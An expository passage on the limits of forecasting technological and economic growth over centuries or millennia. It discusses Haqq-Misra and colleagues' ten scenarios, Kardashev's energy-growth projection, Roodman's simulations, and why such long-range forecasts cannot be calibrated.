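Some researchers avoid giving probabilities. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) note that the usual methods for studying the future cover years or decades, and that no general method exists for centuries or millennia. They listed possible economic, political, social and technological arrangements, discarded inconsistent combinations, and merged similar ones, which left ten scenarios for the next thousand years. Growth has stopped in three scenarios, two have collapsed into a stable state, one alternates between growth and collapse, and four are still growing. Only one includes growth rapid enough that it might lead to interstellar expansion.

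The ten scenarios show what might be possible, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues say explicitly that they are not judging how likely each one is. The scenarios therefore don't imply that rapid expansion has a one in ten chance. Readers who have to choose between policies still have to decide for themselves how much weight each scenario deserves.

Simple projections can be very wrong even when the arithmetic is right. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated that if energy use grew by 1 percent a year, it would match the output of the sun in 3,200 years and that of 100 billion stars in 5,800 years. But the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could reach most of its stars in that time, even at the speed of light.

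Tiny differences in starting conditions can matter as much as the growth rate. In one of Roodman's simulations without random shocks, two economies begin with the same population, but one has about 0.3 percent more of every other input. The richer economy takes off after about 1,800 years, while the other never escapes poverty. Nobody can measure Stone Age or present-day conditions that precisely. This weakens forecasts of when something will happen more than it weakens a forecast that growth will eventually meet a physical limit, because many different paths would reach that limit.

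Forecasters also cannot learn from their mistakes over such periods. A weather forecaster who gives a 26 percent chance of rain on many days can check whether it rained on about a quarter of them. Nobody can check a 26 percent chance of a cap on growth this way, because there is only one history and the result may take thousands of years to arrive. Forecasters can test some of the inputs sooner, such as how quickly rivals copy a leader's technology or whether treaties hold, but a good record on those questions would be of little help in predicting what a ruler with no rivals would want.
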